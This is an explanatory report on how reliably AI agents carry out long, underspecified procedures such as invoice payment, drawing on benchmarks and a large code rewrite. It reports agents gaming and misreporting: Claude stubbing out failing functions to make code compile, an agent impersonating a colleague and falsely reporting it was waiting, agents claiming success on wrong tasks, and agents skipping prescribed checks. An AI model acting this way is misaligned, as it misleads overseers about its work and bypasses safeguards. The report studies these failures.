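# How reliably AI agents carry out long procedures that are not fully spelled out

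## Background: procedures, exceptions and learned agents

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by acting, looking at the result and choosing its next action. A learned agent makes that choice using a trained model rather than rules written by a programmer. Today the model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. Organisations already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

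Much office work follows procedures, which are sequences of steps, with conditions and rules, for achieving a result. Organisations often write them down as standard operating procedures (SOPs). A long SOP may have dozens or hundreds of steps, and it usually leaves some terms undefined and omits cases its writer did not foresee. Employees handle these gaps by using their judgement or asking someone. A learned agent is reliable to the extent that it can do the same throughout the procedure, in case after case.

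### A procedure for paying invoices

Suppose a company pays its suppliers by following a written 40-step procedure. A clerk first opens the invoice, records the supplier, date and amount, and checks that nobody has already paid it. The clerk then finds the purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and the goods receipt (the warehouse's record of what arrived) and compares both with the invoice line by line, which accountants call three-way matching. The remaining steps are checking the tax, account codes and supplier details, getting a manager's approval, making the payment and filing the paperwork. Most of the 40 steps are routine and clear.

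In the matching part, the sentence "small differences may be accepted" is unclear. The company ordered 200 air filters at €12 each, for a total of €2,400, and the supplier has billed €2,436. The agent can't tell whether the €36 difference counts as small, because the sentence gives no amount or percentage. It also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each line or to the whole invoice, or who may accept the difference. This is an example of underspecification, which means that instructions omit information needed to determine the right action, or give it ambiguously.

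An exception is a case in which the normal next step is wrong, forbidden or impossible. In a partial delivery, for example, only 120 of the 200 filters have arrived, but the invoice covers all of them. If the clerk approves the invoice, which is the normal next step, the company pays for 80 filters it does not have. If the clerk rejects the invoice outright, the supplier gets nothing for the 120 it delivered.

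An invoice may match in every respect except the supplier's bank account, which differs from the one on file. The supplier may have changed banks, but a forged invoice would look the same, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back. The right action is to stop and have a person confirm the account with the supplier, even though nothing prevents the remaining steps from going through.

### Why written procedures are incomplete

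In the summer of 1979 Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied very similar work in the accounting office of a large corporation. Her *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) gives, in seven steps, the office's procedure for paying a supplier, from the purchase order to filing the paid invoice behind a copy of the cheque. It mentions partial deliveries as a "routine complication".

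The case she recorded began when a vendor sent an overdue notice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order and said that paying for them would close the order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the files showed payment only for items 3 and 8. The auditing clerk and the supervisor went through the vendor's folder until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page without a first. The $117 tax on that page did not match the goods it listed. The missing page must therefore have billed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the vendor, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page in return.

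None of this detective work appears in the seven steps, and Suchman argues that a longer list would not have included it either. The people in the office treated the procedure as a partial inventory of possible courses of action and desired outcomes, and worked out what it required in each case, whereas a computer scientist would treat it as a fixed sequence of operations. Making the procedure complete would be an endless task. Suchman offers this single episode only as suggestive, but it seems unlikely that an eighth or ninth step would have been enough.

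Once the clerk and the supervisor had established what had happened, the office could pay as though the record were complete and fill in the documents afterwards. Suchman treats this as ordinary, honest record-keeping, and it was, because they had found out the truth first. An agent that filled in the same documents without finding out what had happened would be fabricating them, but the finished file could look identical, so an auditor might not be able to tell the difference from the file alone.

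Suchman widened the argument in a doctoral thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. Suchman argues that plans are necessarily vague because they have to accommodate circumstances that nobody can foresee. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain. A plan can likewise be short because the person following it can look around. Her test case was a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that users' actions reflect underlying plans. The system was insensitive to users' particular circumstances, which she judged a fundamental limitation. The map comparison matters for an agent that pays invoices, because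 the agent can look only at what its software connections return and cannot go to the warehouse to count filters.

Procedures can also have gaps because people know more than they can state, as Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Someone can recognise a face without being able to list the features they recognised it by, and an experienced clerk may feel that an invoice is odd without being able to state the rule. The economist David Autor called this "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. It helps explain why computers took over so much routine work but not many of the tasks that people find easy, since a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state. Autor saw machine learning as one way to automate such tasks, because a system that learns from examples does not need the rule.

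"Small differences may be accepted" is a humbler case than either. Somebody could have written down an amount, and did not.

### Scripts and learned agents

The older way to automate such work is to write a script. In offices, the common form is robotic process automation, software that fills in forms and clicks through screens by fixed rules. A script needs a branch for every case it must handle, so the effort of writing it depends on how many different paths the work can take.

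Real purchasing data illustrate how many different sequences of steps a procedure can produce. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a data set from a multinational maker of paints and coatings, covers 251,734 order items and almost 1.6 million events recorded by 607 people and 20 automated batch users. It contains only 42 kinds of activity, but they combine in many ways. The company has four flows for matching or not matching an invoice, and a single order line can have many receipts and invoices, such as twelve for a year's rent or sometimes hundreds of receipts for logistics services. *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions* (2020) took a random tenth of the log, restricted to sequences of at most 30 events, and found 3,255 different sequences among 24,900 items.

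That figure overstates the difficulty. Most items are short and routine. Three quarters have at most six events, which is why *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes* (2023) left the log out of its tests. (An event is coarser than a step. Recording an invoice is one event but may take a lot of reading and comparing.) *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020), which treats a low number of variants as a sign that a process suits scripting, filtered the same log down to 197,010 items (78% of the total) that followed only 136 sequences. The share depends on the filters, but it suggests that a modest script could handle most of the volume and that the variety is in the remaining fifth or so. Exceptions are also slow. Items on which someone changed the quantity by hand took a month longer on average.

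A learned agent can often respond sensibly to the partial delivery of 120 filters out of 200 without a branch written for it, much as a new employee with some experience would, because its model has learned from a great deal of text, some of it about bookkeeping. The same ability creates a risk. When a well-built script reaches a case it has no branch for, it halts or puts the item on an error list, but a learned agent that reaches "small differences may be accepted" can settle on one reading and carry on without telling anyone, then settle on another the next week. Scripts also miss whatever they don't check, so one that compares only prices and quantities will pay into the forger's account every time.

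According to Reid and colleagues, language models are unreliable in different ways from people. The models make up answers, lose track of a task as their context grows, react to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence. The researchers also distinguish capability from reliability. Capability is success under given conditions, while reliability is consistent success over repeated trials, which is what a company processing thousands of invoices a month needs.

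### The loop of model, harness and tools

A language model only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software called a harness. Reid and colleagues describe the agent's loop as plan, act, observe, repeat, and use a separate term, scaffold, for the software that adds tools and memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness that builds the context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks and recovery. This simpler definition is enough for most purposes.

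For the invoice, the loop runs roughly like this. The harness places the 40-step procedure and the new invoice in the model's context, the text the model can read at that moment. The model writes a request to look up the purchase order. The harness passes the request to the accounting system and adds the answer, called an observation, to the context. The model reads the answer, perhaps notes that the quantities differ, and writes its next request. The harness may wait for a human to approve a payment before it goes out. The loop continues until the model declares the work finished or the harness ends the loop because time or money has run out.

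One passage through the task from start to finish is a run, and the record of it is the trajectory. Wang and colleagues write the trajectory as an alternating sequence

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a₍T−1₎, o_T, x_T

in which each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, each a an action, and each o the observation that follows it. The agent sees only part of x. If the warehouse entered 120 filters as 200, the true state and the observed one differ from the start, and every later step can be faultless and still lead to a wrong payment.

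Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and rule-based automation also have a loop of this kind. The new element in learned agents is the general-purpose model inside the loop.

### Planning and execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Even with a good written procedure, an agent may still have to do some planning, and execution may still be hard.

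Their experiment is evidence against the second half of that assumption. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The context contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. These models had to answer without reasoning first, and Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before answering can carry out much longer tasks. The result still shows that a model given a complete plan may fail to carry it out correctly.

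The separation of planning from execution goes back to Frederick Taylor's *Scientific Management* of 1911, in which managers plan the work and employees carry out the specified steps. Suchman's study of an accounting office casts doubt on that separation, because the clerk and supervisor were supposed to be executing a procedure but spent their time deciding what to do next. The 40 steps also involve both kinds of work. Copying an invoice number is execution, and an agent can get it wrong by a slip. The partial delivery requires new planning during the run, and an agent can make a bad decision and then carry it out without error. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer rule won't prevent slips, and rechecking the arithmetic won't correct a misread rule.

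### How a run can end

Wang and colleagues describe a task by a goal condition G, a set of invariants I (conditions that must hold wherever they apply), a set A of authorised actions and a budget B of resources. This gives more to grade a run on than whether the invoice got paid. For the invoice, G might be that the supplier has the correct amount and the documents are on file. The invariants would include that the company never pays the same invoice twice. A would include scheduling a payment but not editing a supplier's bank details.

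The task counts as completed if G holds in the final state x_T. It counts as completed within the rules if, in addition, every action belonged to A and the invariants held. In a safe stop, the agent does not reach G but abstains or passes the case to a person in a way the specification permits.

| Case | Paid, but outside the rules | Paid within the rules | Safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| €36 too much on the invoice | The agent accepts the difference without authority to do so | The agent accepts it under a limit that the company has set | The agent asks the supervisor what counts as small |
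| 120 of 200 filters delivered | The agent pays for all 200 | The agent pays for 120 and keeps the order open for the rest | The agent holds the invoice and asks the purchasing department |
| New bank account | The agent pays into the new account | Not open to the agent until a person has confirmed the account | The agent leaves the invoice unpaid and reports the change |

A run can also reach none of these endings. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent acted outside its task, achieved nothing and never stopped to check.

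Wang and colleagues observe that stopping can preserve safety but also prevent an agent from completing its task. An agent that refers every invoice to the supervisor breaks no rules but doesn't reduce anyone's work. How often an agent should stop depends on how much harm a wrong payment would do and how disruptive an interruption would be, and both differ between a €36 discrepancy and a changed bank account.

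A company considering handing over the 40 steps therefore needs to answer three questions. The first is whether agents can complete the clear steps without error, given that small error rates add up over a long run, and handle the unclear ones as the company would want. The second is how the company would know, since an agent can make a correct payment after skipping a check, its report of success may be false, and one good run is weak evidence about the next hundred. The third is where agents fail. If the company knows whether its agent misread the rule on small differences or mistyped an amount at step 23, it can tell whether to rewrite a sentence of the procedure or add a check before the payment.

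## How much of the procedure to write down

A company that hands its 40 invoice steps to an agent must decide how much of the procedure to fix in advance. It can write down only the result it wants and a test for it. It can put its existing prose procedure in the model's context, or rewrite the prose as exact rules. It can have software release the steps one at a time. Or it can write a program that runs the procedure and calls the model only where a step needs judgement. Each option leaves the agent less to decide than the one before it.

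| What the company writes | What this means for the 200 air filters | What chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A goal and a test | "Pay suppliers what we owe them", with a test that compares payments with orders and receipts | The agent |
| A prose procedure | "Small differences may be accepted" | The agent, from its reading of the text |
| Exact rules | Accept up to 2% per line, so the €36 (1.5%) passes | The agent, within the rules |
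| Steps released singly | The same 2% rule, visible only once the agent reaches the matching step | A server that holds the procedure |
| A program | Code works out the 1.5%, and the model judges only whether "AF-20" on the invoice is the filter on the order | The program |

### A goal and a test

One well-documented case of working from a goal and a test is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite all of it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it.

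Nobody wrote out the steps for translating 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Sumner instead used a test suite with more than a million individual checks of what Bun should do. The tests were in a third language, so the same suite could check both the old version and the new one. Once Claude had translated the files, none of the code worked, and the compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) listed about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude used those errors, and then the failing tests, as their list of things to fix. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and by 14 May it was zero.

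Sumner still put a lot in writing. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the old code should look in the new, and the result became a guide that every copy of Claude had to follow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also lists this preparation as the first step of the project. He tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. Two minutes into the full translation, the copies were undoing one another's changes, so he banned the commands they had used. He also had the old code, which completely described the behaviour he wanted, and few offices have anything like that for their own work.

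An agent can pass a test without doing the work. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile. He told the copies of Claude that reviewed the work to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later Claude had stopped adding placeholders. Before accepting the new version, he checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

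The rewrite passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. One was caused by a temporary value left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit that limit, but presumably no test project was big enough to.

These figures come from Sumner, as do the cost of about $165,000 at list prices and the estimate that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude. There is some outside evidence that the result is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number that was not yet on general release in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

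The invoice office could not work this way. Claude could run the tests thousands of times and learn from each failure because a failed test only used some computing time, but a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. A test that compares a payment with the order and the receipt also cannot detect that the warehouse counted 120 filters as 200.

### The procedure as prose

Most organisations already have a procedure in prose, and the simplest course is to let the agent read it. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Experts drafted procedures based on real industrial practice, for work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods, checking business customers and inspecting aircraft. An older Claude model then tidied the text and generated the tools and test cases, and the experts checked the results. The published table lists 13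 procedures from 12 lines of business, with 2,411 tasks. The procedures average about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. The tools return stored answers, so every agent works under the same conditions.

Nandi and colleagues illustrate the kind of gap they mean with a Texas university clinic's procedure for registering patients. Steps 4 and 6 both tell staff to verify the insurance, but the procedure doesn't explain how to do it or why it should happen twice, which clinic staff would probably know.

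They ran two simple agents. The function-calling agent requests tools directly, for up to ten rounds. The ReAct agent writes out its reasoning before each action, for up to 15 rounds, and must use at least one tool before concluding. The table shows the average share of tasks with the right final answer.

| Model | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69.4% | 66.4% |
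| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.7% | not tested |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 52.2% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4% | not tested |

The average for Claude 4 Opus has a standard error of about 8 points across the 13 procedures, so the order of the top six models means little. Nandi and colleagues may still be right to conclude that a newer model is not necessarily a better one. The first version of the benchmark (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) had ten procedures, and average success was 27% for function calling and 48% for ReAct. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

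Success rates vary much more between procedures than between models. The best combination of model and agent got every patient registration right, but the best result for checking business customers was 58%. The number of steps does not explain this. Agents succeeded on 84% of tasks in a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but on 28% in a video-labelling procedure with 8 steps and 2 decision points. The text of the video procedure is much longer, and 20 of its 26 tools are decoys. When Nandi and colleagues removed the decoys, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate on this procedure rose from 20.8% to 37%.

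Claude 4 Opus marked nearly every task as complete, including the 28% that its ReAct version got wrong. A company that relied on the agent's own report would have missed almost all of those errors.

SOP-Bench is still easier than office work, because the experts made sure that every task has one right answer, even though the procedures contain vague passages. A rule such as "Small differences may be accepted" could appear there only if a limit were defined somewhere, because otherwise nobody could mark the answers.

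### Exact rules

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures as rules, using the vocabulary of a 1997 internet standard in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. Adding these words alone made almost no difference in early trials. The version that worked also named the exact tool and its inputs for each step, gave thresholds for decisions, and covered edge cases.

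They compared the versions using one model, DeepSeek V3.2. Averaged over 12 procedures, it succeeded on 60.8% of tasks with the plain prose, 61.5% with the prose plus a description of the tools, and 82.6% with the rules. Changing only the text therefore raised the success rate by almost 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the first and seventh models in the ReAct column above.

Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because Schabert and Peters corrected errors in the rules for four procedures after running pilots on the same tasks they used in the final evaluation. A company can also correct its rules by trying them on last month's invoices, but it should then measure success on different invoices.

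Rewriting the prose also means settling questions it left open. To write the rule for small differences, somebody has to choose between 2% and €50 as the limit, and say whether it applies to each line or to the whole invoice. The agent then doesn't have to guess, so its choice doesn't vary from week to week.

### Skill files and the right amount of detail

Evidence on skill files suggests that a company should not write down everything it knows, even if exact rules help. A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts, templates or worked examples, which an agent can open when it needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. The invoice office might have one skill for matching invoices and another for new suppliers.

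In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills. To keep the skills from giving away the answers, contributors wrote them independently of the tasks, and the task instructions did not mention them. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Success rates rose by 12.6 points on office tasks and 28.8 points on natural science tasks. Li and colleagues think that skills help most where a model's training data contained little about the procedure.

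Gains varied widely with the length of the skill. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, those with detailed skills gained 14.5, and those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. But these were different tasks, and the longer documents may have accompanied harder ones. Agents did worse with skills than without on 13 tasks. The reasons included instructions that called for a needlessly heavy method or displaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself. The largest drop, 7.4 points, was four runs out of 54, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

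The two studies agree more than they first appear to. Schabert and Peters added tool names, limits and edge cases, which an agent cannot work out for itself. Li and colleagues recommend the same sort of content and advise against aiming for completeness. For example, an invoice procedure needs the 2% limit and the name of the person who can approve an exception, but probably not a page explaining what a purchase order is.

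In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, agents that had to write their own skills succeeded 8 to 12 points less often than agents without any. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the content was wrong but stated confidently. Claude also helped write Sumner's porting guide, but an expert spent three hours on it, other copies of the model reviewed it, and the expert read the result.

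In practice, an agent in an office must find the right skill among whatever somebody has installed, and Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from skills picked by hand for the task. It proposes a test in which agents choose skills themselves, though its first version has no results yet. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the set of tasks in SkillsBench changed between versions, as did the instructions and skills for some of the tasks that remained.

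### Right answers without the checks

A correct answer does not show that the agent followed the procedure. To find out how often the two come apart, Schabert and Peters looked at which tools the agents had called. For each task they took the set N of tools that the procedure requires and the set C of tools that the agent used, and calculated

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

that is, the share of the required tools that the agent called at least once. They counted a run as adherent if coverage was at least one half. Process adherence is then the share of runs that are adherent. Grounded success is the share of all runs that are adherent and also reach the right answer.

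Their main study had 15,475 runs on 13 procedures, with four models whose parameters anyone can download: Ministral 3 8B, which is small, and DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, which are large. The main results leave out video labelling, which branches too widely for the measure. With the full set of rules in the prompt, between 2.1% and 4.5% of runs reached the right answer without adherence. That looks negligible, but the average hides one procedure, the check on business customers. There, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came without the prescribed checks. (Schabert and Peters write that these runs called none of the checks, though their measure by itself establishes only that the runs called fewer than half.)

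Clearer rules seem to have made correct answers without tool use more common. In the comparison with DeepSeek V3.2, such answers were 0.3% of the correct ones with plain prose and 5.1% with exact rules. Schabert and Peters think this is because a model that knows the thresholds can often infer the answer from the case itself and skip the tools. The gain from exact rules shrinks from 21.8 points to 17.8 when only grounded successes are counted.

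Skipping a check can matter even when the agent's answers are right. Nearly all changes to the bank account on an invoice are genuine, so an agent that never confirms them with the supplier will be right almost every time and will score very well on a test with few forgeries. But the check exists to catch the rare forged invoice. A regulator or an auditor will also want evidence that the check took place, whatever the outcome.

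### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters' remedy is to move the procedure out of the prompt and onto a server, which gives the agent one step at a time. The agent connects to the server through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for linking models to tools and data. The server releases the next step only after the agent carries out the current one and sends back a record of what it did, so the agent cannot read ahead or change the order. The server relies on the agent's own report that a step is complete, so it would accept a false report, although the tool records would expose it later.

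The table compares the same rules in the prompt and released singly.

| Model | Process adherence | Grounded success | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (within chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

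Correct answers reached without following the procedure almost disappeared, falling to 0.2–0.3% of runs. The small model gained 6.5 points of grounded success. It could carry out single steps but often lost its place in the full text, and the server now kept track of that for it. However, about two thirds of its gain came from answers that were already correct before, but for which it now also carried out the checks.

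The large models became slightly less accurate, because their shortcuts had often produced right answers that proper execution did not always reproduce. The clearest example is the check on business customers. With the rules in the prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 got 73 of 90 cases right, but 36 of those without running the checks. With single steps it got only 35 right, all with the checks. Schabert and Peters see trading unaudited accuracy for audited accuracy as the purpose of the method, which is reasonable for a bank that must document every check. But the agent still got most of the cases wrong after running the checks.

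The agents also became somewhat more predictable. Among adherent runs, the share that followed the most common sequence of tool calls rose for all four models, though the rise was clearly more than chance only for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5. On the dangerous goods procedure, GLM 5 went from six different sequences to one. Ministral used more sequences than before, even though it ran the right tools more often.

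### The limits of step-by-step control

The adherence figures depend on a loose threshold. Suppose the invoice procedure requires five tools, which fetch the order, fetch the receipt, compare the lines, check the bank account and request approval. An agent that calls only the first three has a coverage of 0.6 and counts as adherent, although it has skipped the two that prevent fraud. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the calls, their inputs or whether the agent used the results.

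When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half of them, the result reversed for two of the large models. Adherence was lower with single steps than with the rules in the prompt, at 84% against 87% for GLM 5 and 83% against 89% for Kimi K2.5. They could not determine which tools each task needs, because SOP-Bench does not record it. A list drawn from successful runs with the full prompt made single steps look worse, and a list drawn from successful runs with single steps made them look better. The improvement for the small model held under every definition they tried, but it is uncertain whether the large models improve.

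Branching procedures are a further difficulty. Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose by 39.8 points in detecting falsified web traffic, where agents with the full text had followed the procedure poorly. It fell in two decision trees, by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14.0 in the harder of two fraud procedures. An agent at one branch of a tree may need to know what comes later. In the partial delivery of 120 filters, an agent that must accept or reject the invoice at step 14 will choose badly if the instruction for splitting an invoice appears only at step 20.

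An agent that sees one step at a time also cannot make up for mistakes in the procedure. In the customer service pilot runs, the rules led agents to check whether a case needed escalating before checking whether it was already resolved, and they scored 14 points lower than with the full prompt. Schabert and Peters used the server's record of each step to find the faulty passage, and another agent reordered it within a minute, which narrowed the gap to 4 points. They cite research that found the same trade-off in human organisations, where strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist.

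In one procedure left out of the main study, a faulty tool for inspecting warehouse packages gave the wrong result on barcodes in 41% of cases. Given single steps, DeepSeek V3.2 relied on the tool and scored 45%. With the full text in its prompt, it scored 57% because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the input data. Ignoring the tool helped here, but as far as anyone can tell, the agent had not noticed the fault, and the same habit led it to skip properly working checks on business customers.

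The comparison also changes several things at once. The single-step agents received shorter instructions and some extra guidance, such as to treat an empty result from a tool as a success. Schabert and Peters also corrected the rules using records that only the single-step method produces. They did not test plain prose released step by step, or single steps that the agent could request in any order. Either might have provided much of the benefit.

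Releasing steps one at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model processes the growing conversation again at every step. Even so, Ministral cost only about 1 cent per task, compared with 2.1 cents for Kimi K2.5 with the full prompt. That is a poor saving for the invoice office, because a single wrong payment would wipe out the savings from many thousands of invoices.

### A program that calls the model

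The most fully specified arrangement is an ordinary program that runs the procedure and calls the model for particular judgements. For the invoice, the program would fetch the documents, compare the amounts, and look up the bank account. It would call the model to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same item, or to identify what a supplier's letter is about, and would accept only answers in a form it can process. Such a program cannot skip a check, but, as with any script, somebody must write every branch. Where most cases follow a few sequences, as in the paint manufacturer's purchasing data, the program can handle those and leave the rest to a freer agent or a person.

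*SOPRAG* (2026) lists several systems along these lines, including Agent-S, which turns written procedures into workflows for agents, and Flow-of-Action, which uses procedures to constrain a group of agents that look for the cause of a fault. The list doesn't show how many companies have adopted the approach or how well it works for them.

The Bun port used it too, although it began from a goal and a test. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each of them a program loop that took a task from a list, gave it to one copy of Claude, had two others look for faults, and passed the findings to a fourth to apply. The program decided what happened next, and Claude decided how to translate a file or repair an error. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner had the loop changed and left the individual mistakes to the next round. He also learned where written instructions were not enough. Some tests opened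 as many network connections as the machine allowed or started about 10,000 processes, so he had the operating system limit the memory and processor time available to them. (The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times anyway.)

None of these studies ran the same procedure both as a program with calls to a model and as a free agent, so the choice between them has to be inferred from partial results. Schabert and Peters suggest a server that picks the next step from what the tools return, which might repair the losses on branching procedures, but they have not tested it. The losses came from hiding the procedure and fixing the order, and a company can guarantee a check without doing either. It can let the agent read all 40 steps and investigate a discrepancy in any sensible order, as the clerk and supervisor in Suchman's study did, while the payment software blocks the payment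 until the bank account matches the one on file or a person has confirmed the new one. This works for conditions that a program can test, including a limit on small differences once someone at the company has set it.

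## When the agent should ask, assume or stop

A 2% limit on small differences fills one gap in the invoice procedure. Other gaps remain, and some will only become apparent when an unusual invoice arrives. The agent can then ask someone, choose the most likely interpretation and continue, or stop. The right choice depends on what is missing, how good the agent's guess is and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

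### Kinds of gap

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on how agents failed on 33 office tasks. An agent can ask someone for any of these, but asking will not help if its tools do not allow it to carry out the request.

| What is missing | Example from the invoice office |
|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce, or what counts as finished | "Deal with this invoice" could mean recording it or paying it |
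| Constraint: limits and rules for the work | "Small differences may be accepted" gives no limit |
| Input: the data or system to use | Two warehouses keep separate receiving records, and the procedure names neither |
| Context: background that the office takes for granted | "Get the manager's approval", in an office with four managers |
| Means: a tool or permission | The agent must phone the supplier but cannot make calls |

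### The price of a question

Suppose the agent's assumption is right with probability q, a wrong assumption costs L, and asking costs c. If the agent assumes, it loses (1 − q)L on average. If it asks and gets the right answer, it loses c. It should therefore ask when

(1 − q)L > c.

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the wait for a reply, and the confidence users lose in an agent that asks too much. They leave it to future work to combine these drawbacks with the benefits of asking into a full decision rule.

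Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a €36 difference on a €2,400 order counts as small, and that asking takes €5 worth of the supervisor's time. If wrongly accepting the difference would cost €200, because an auditor would have to reopen the file, the expected loss from assuming is €20, so the agent should ask. If the mistake would cost only €20, the expected loss is €2, so the agent should assume. Asking and assuming are equally good when the mistake would cost €50. With the new bank account, the whole €2,436 is at stake, so the agent would have to be about 99.8% sure before paying without asking.

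The calculation changes if the same question will come up again. If 50 invoices will have a similar difference, a wrong reading costs 50 × €20 = €1,000. With a 10% chance of a wrong reading, the expected loss is €100, so it is worth paying €5 to ask once. The calculation also changes if the supervisor might be wrong. If the supervisor is right with probability r and the agent with probability q, asking reduces the expected loss by (r − q)L, where L is the loss from a wrong reading. This reduction is zero if the supervisor is only as likely to be right as the agent. The agent also has to estimate q itself, and its estimate may be badly calibrated.

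The risk of guessing wrong also accumulates within a run. An agent that makes five independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If even one wrong guess spoils an invoice at a cost of €20, the expected loss is about €8, which justifies one €5 message asking all five questions. A single guess would not justify a message by itself, because its expected loss is only €2.

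### Removing information from complete tasks

Pu and colleagues measure the effect of gaps by removing information from tasks with complete instructions. A language model splits the instructions into pieces, such as a file name or a date range. It scores each piece for the damage a wrong value would do and for how easily an agent could guess the value. Each piece's priority is its damage score times one minus its guessability score, which has the same form as (1 − q)L. The model then deletes one or two pieces and rewords the sentence so that it reads smoothly. In a payroll task, for example, the altered instructions still name the attendance file, the pay rates and the output columns, but omit the calculation.

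Agents then try each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the results vary, and benign if agents reliably fill it in. They discard alterations that produce a different complete task, such as finding all users instead of those aged 18 to 34. The final set has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

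The tasks come from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three runs, averaged over the models. (This is generous, since an office pays an invoice only once.)

| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, agent may ask |
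|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the lost performance in MCP-Atlas but only about a fifth in TheAgentCompany. The size of the loss is weak evidence about real offices, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that agents could handle and then included a fixed share of altered versions that had made the agents fail.

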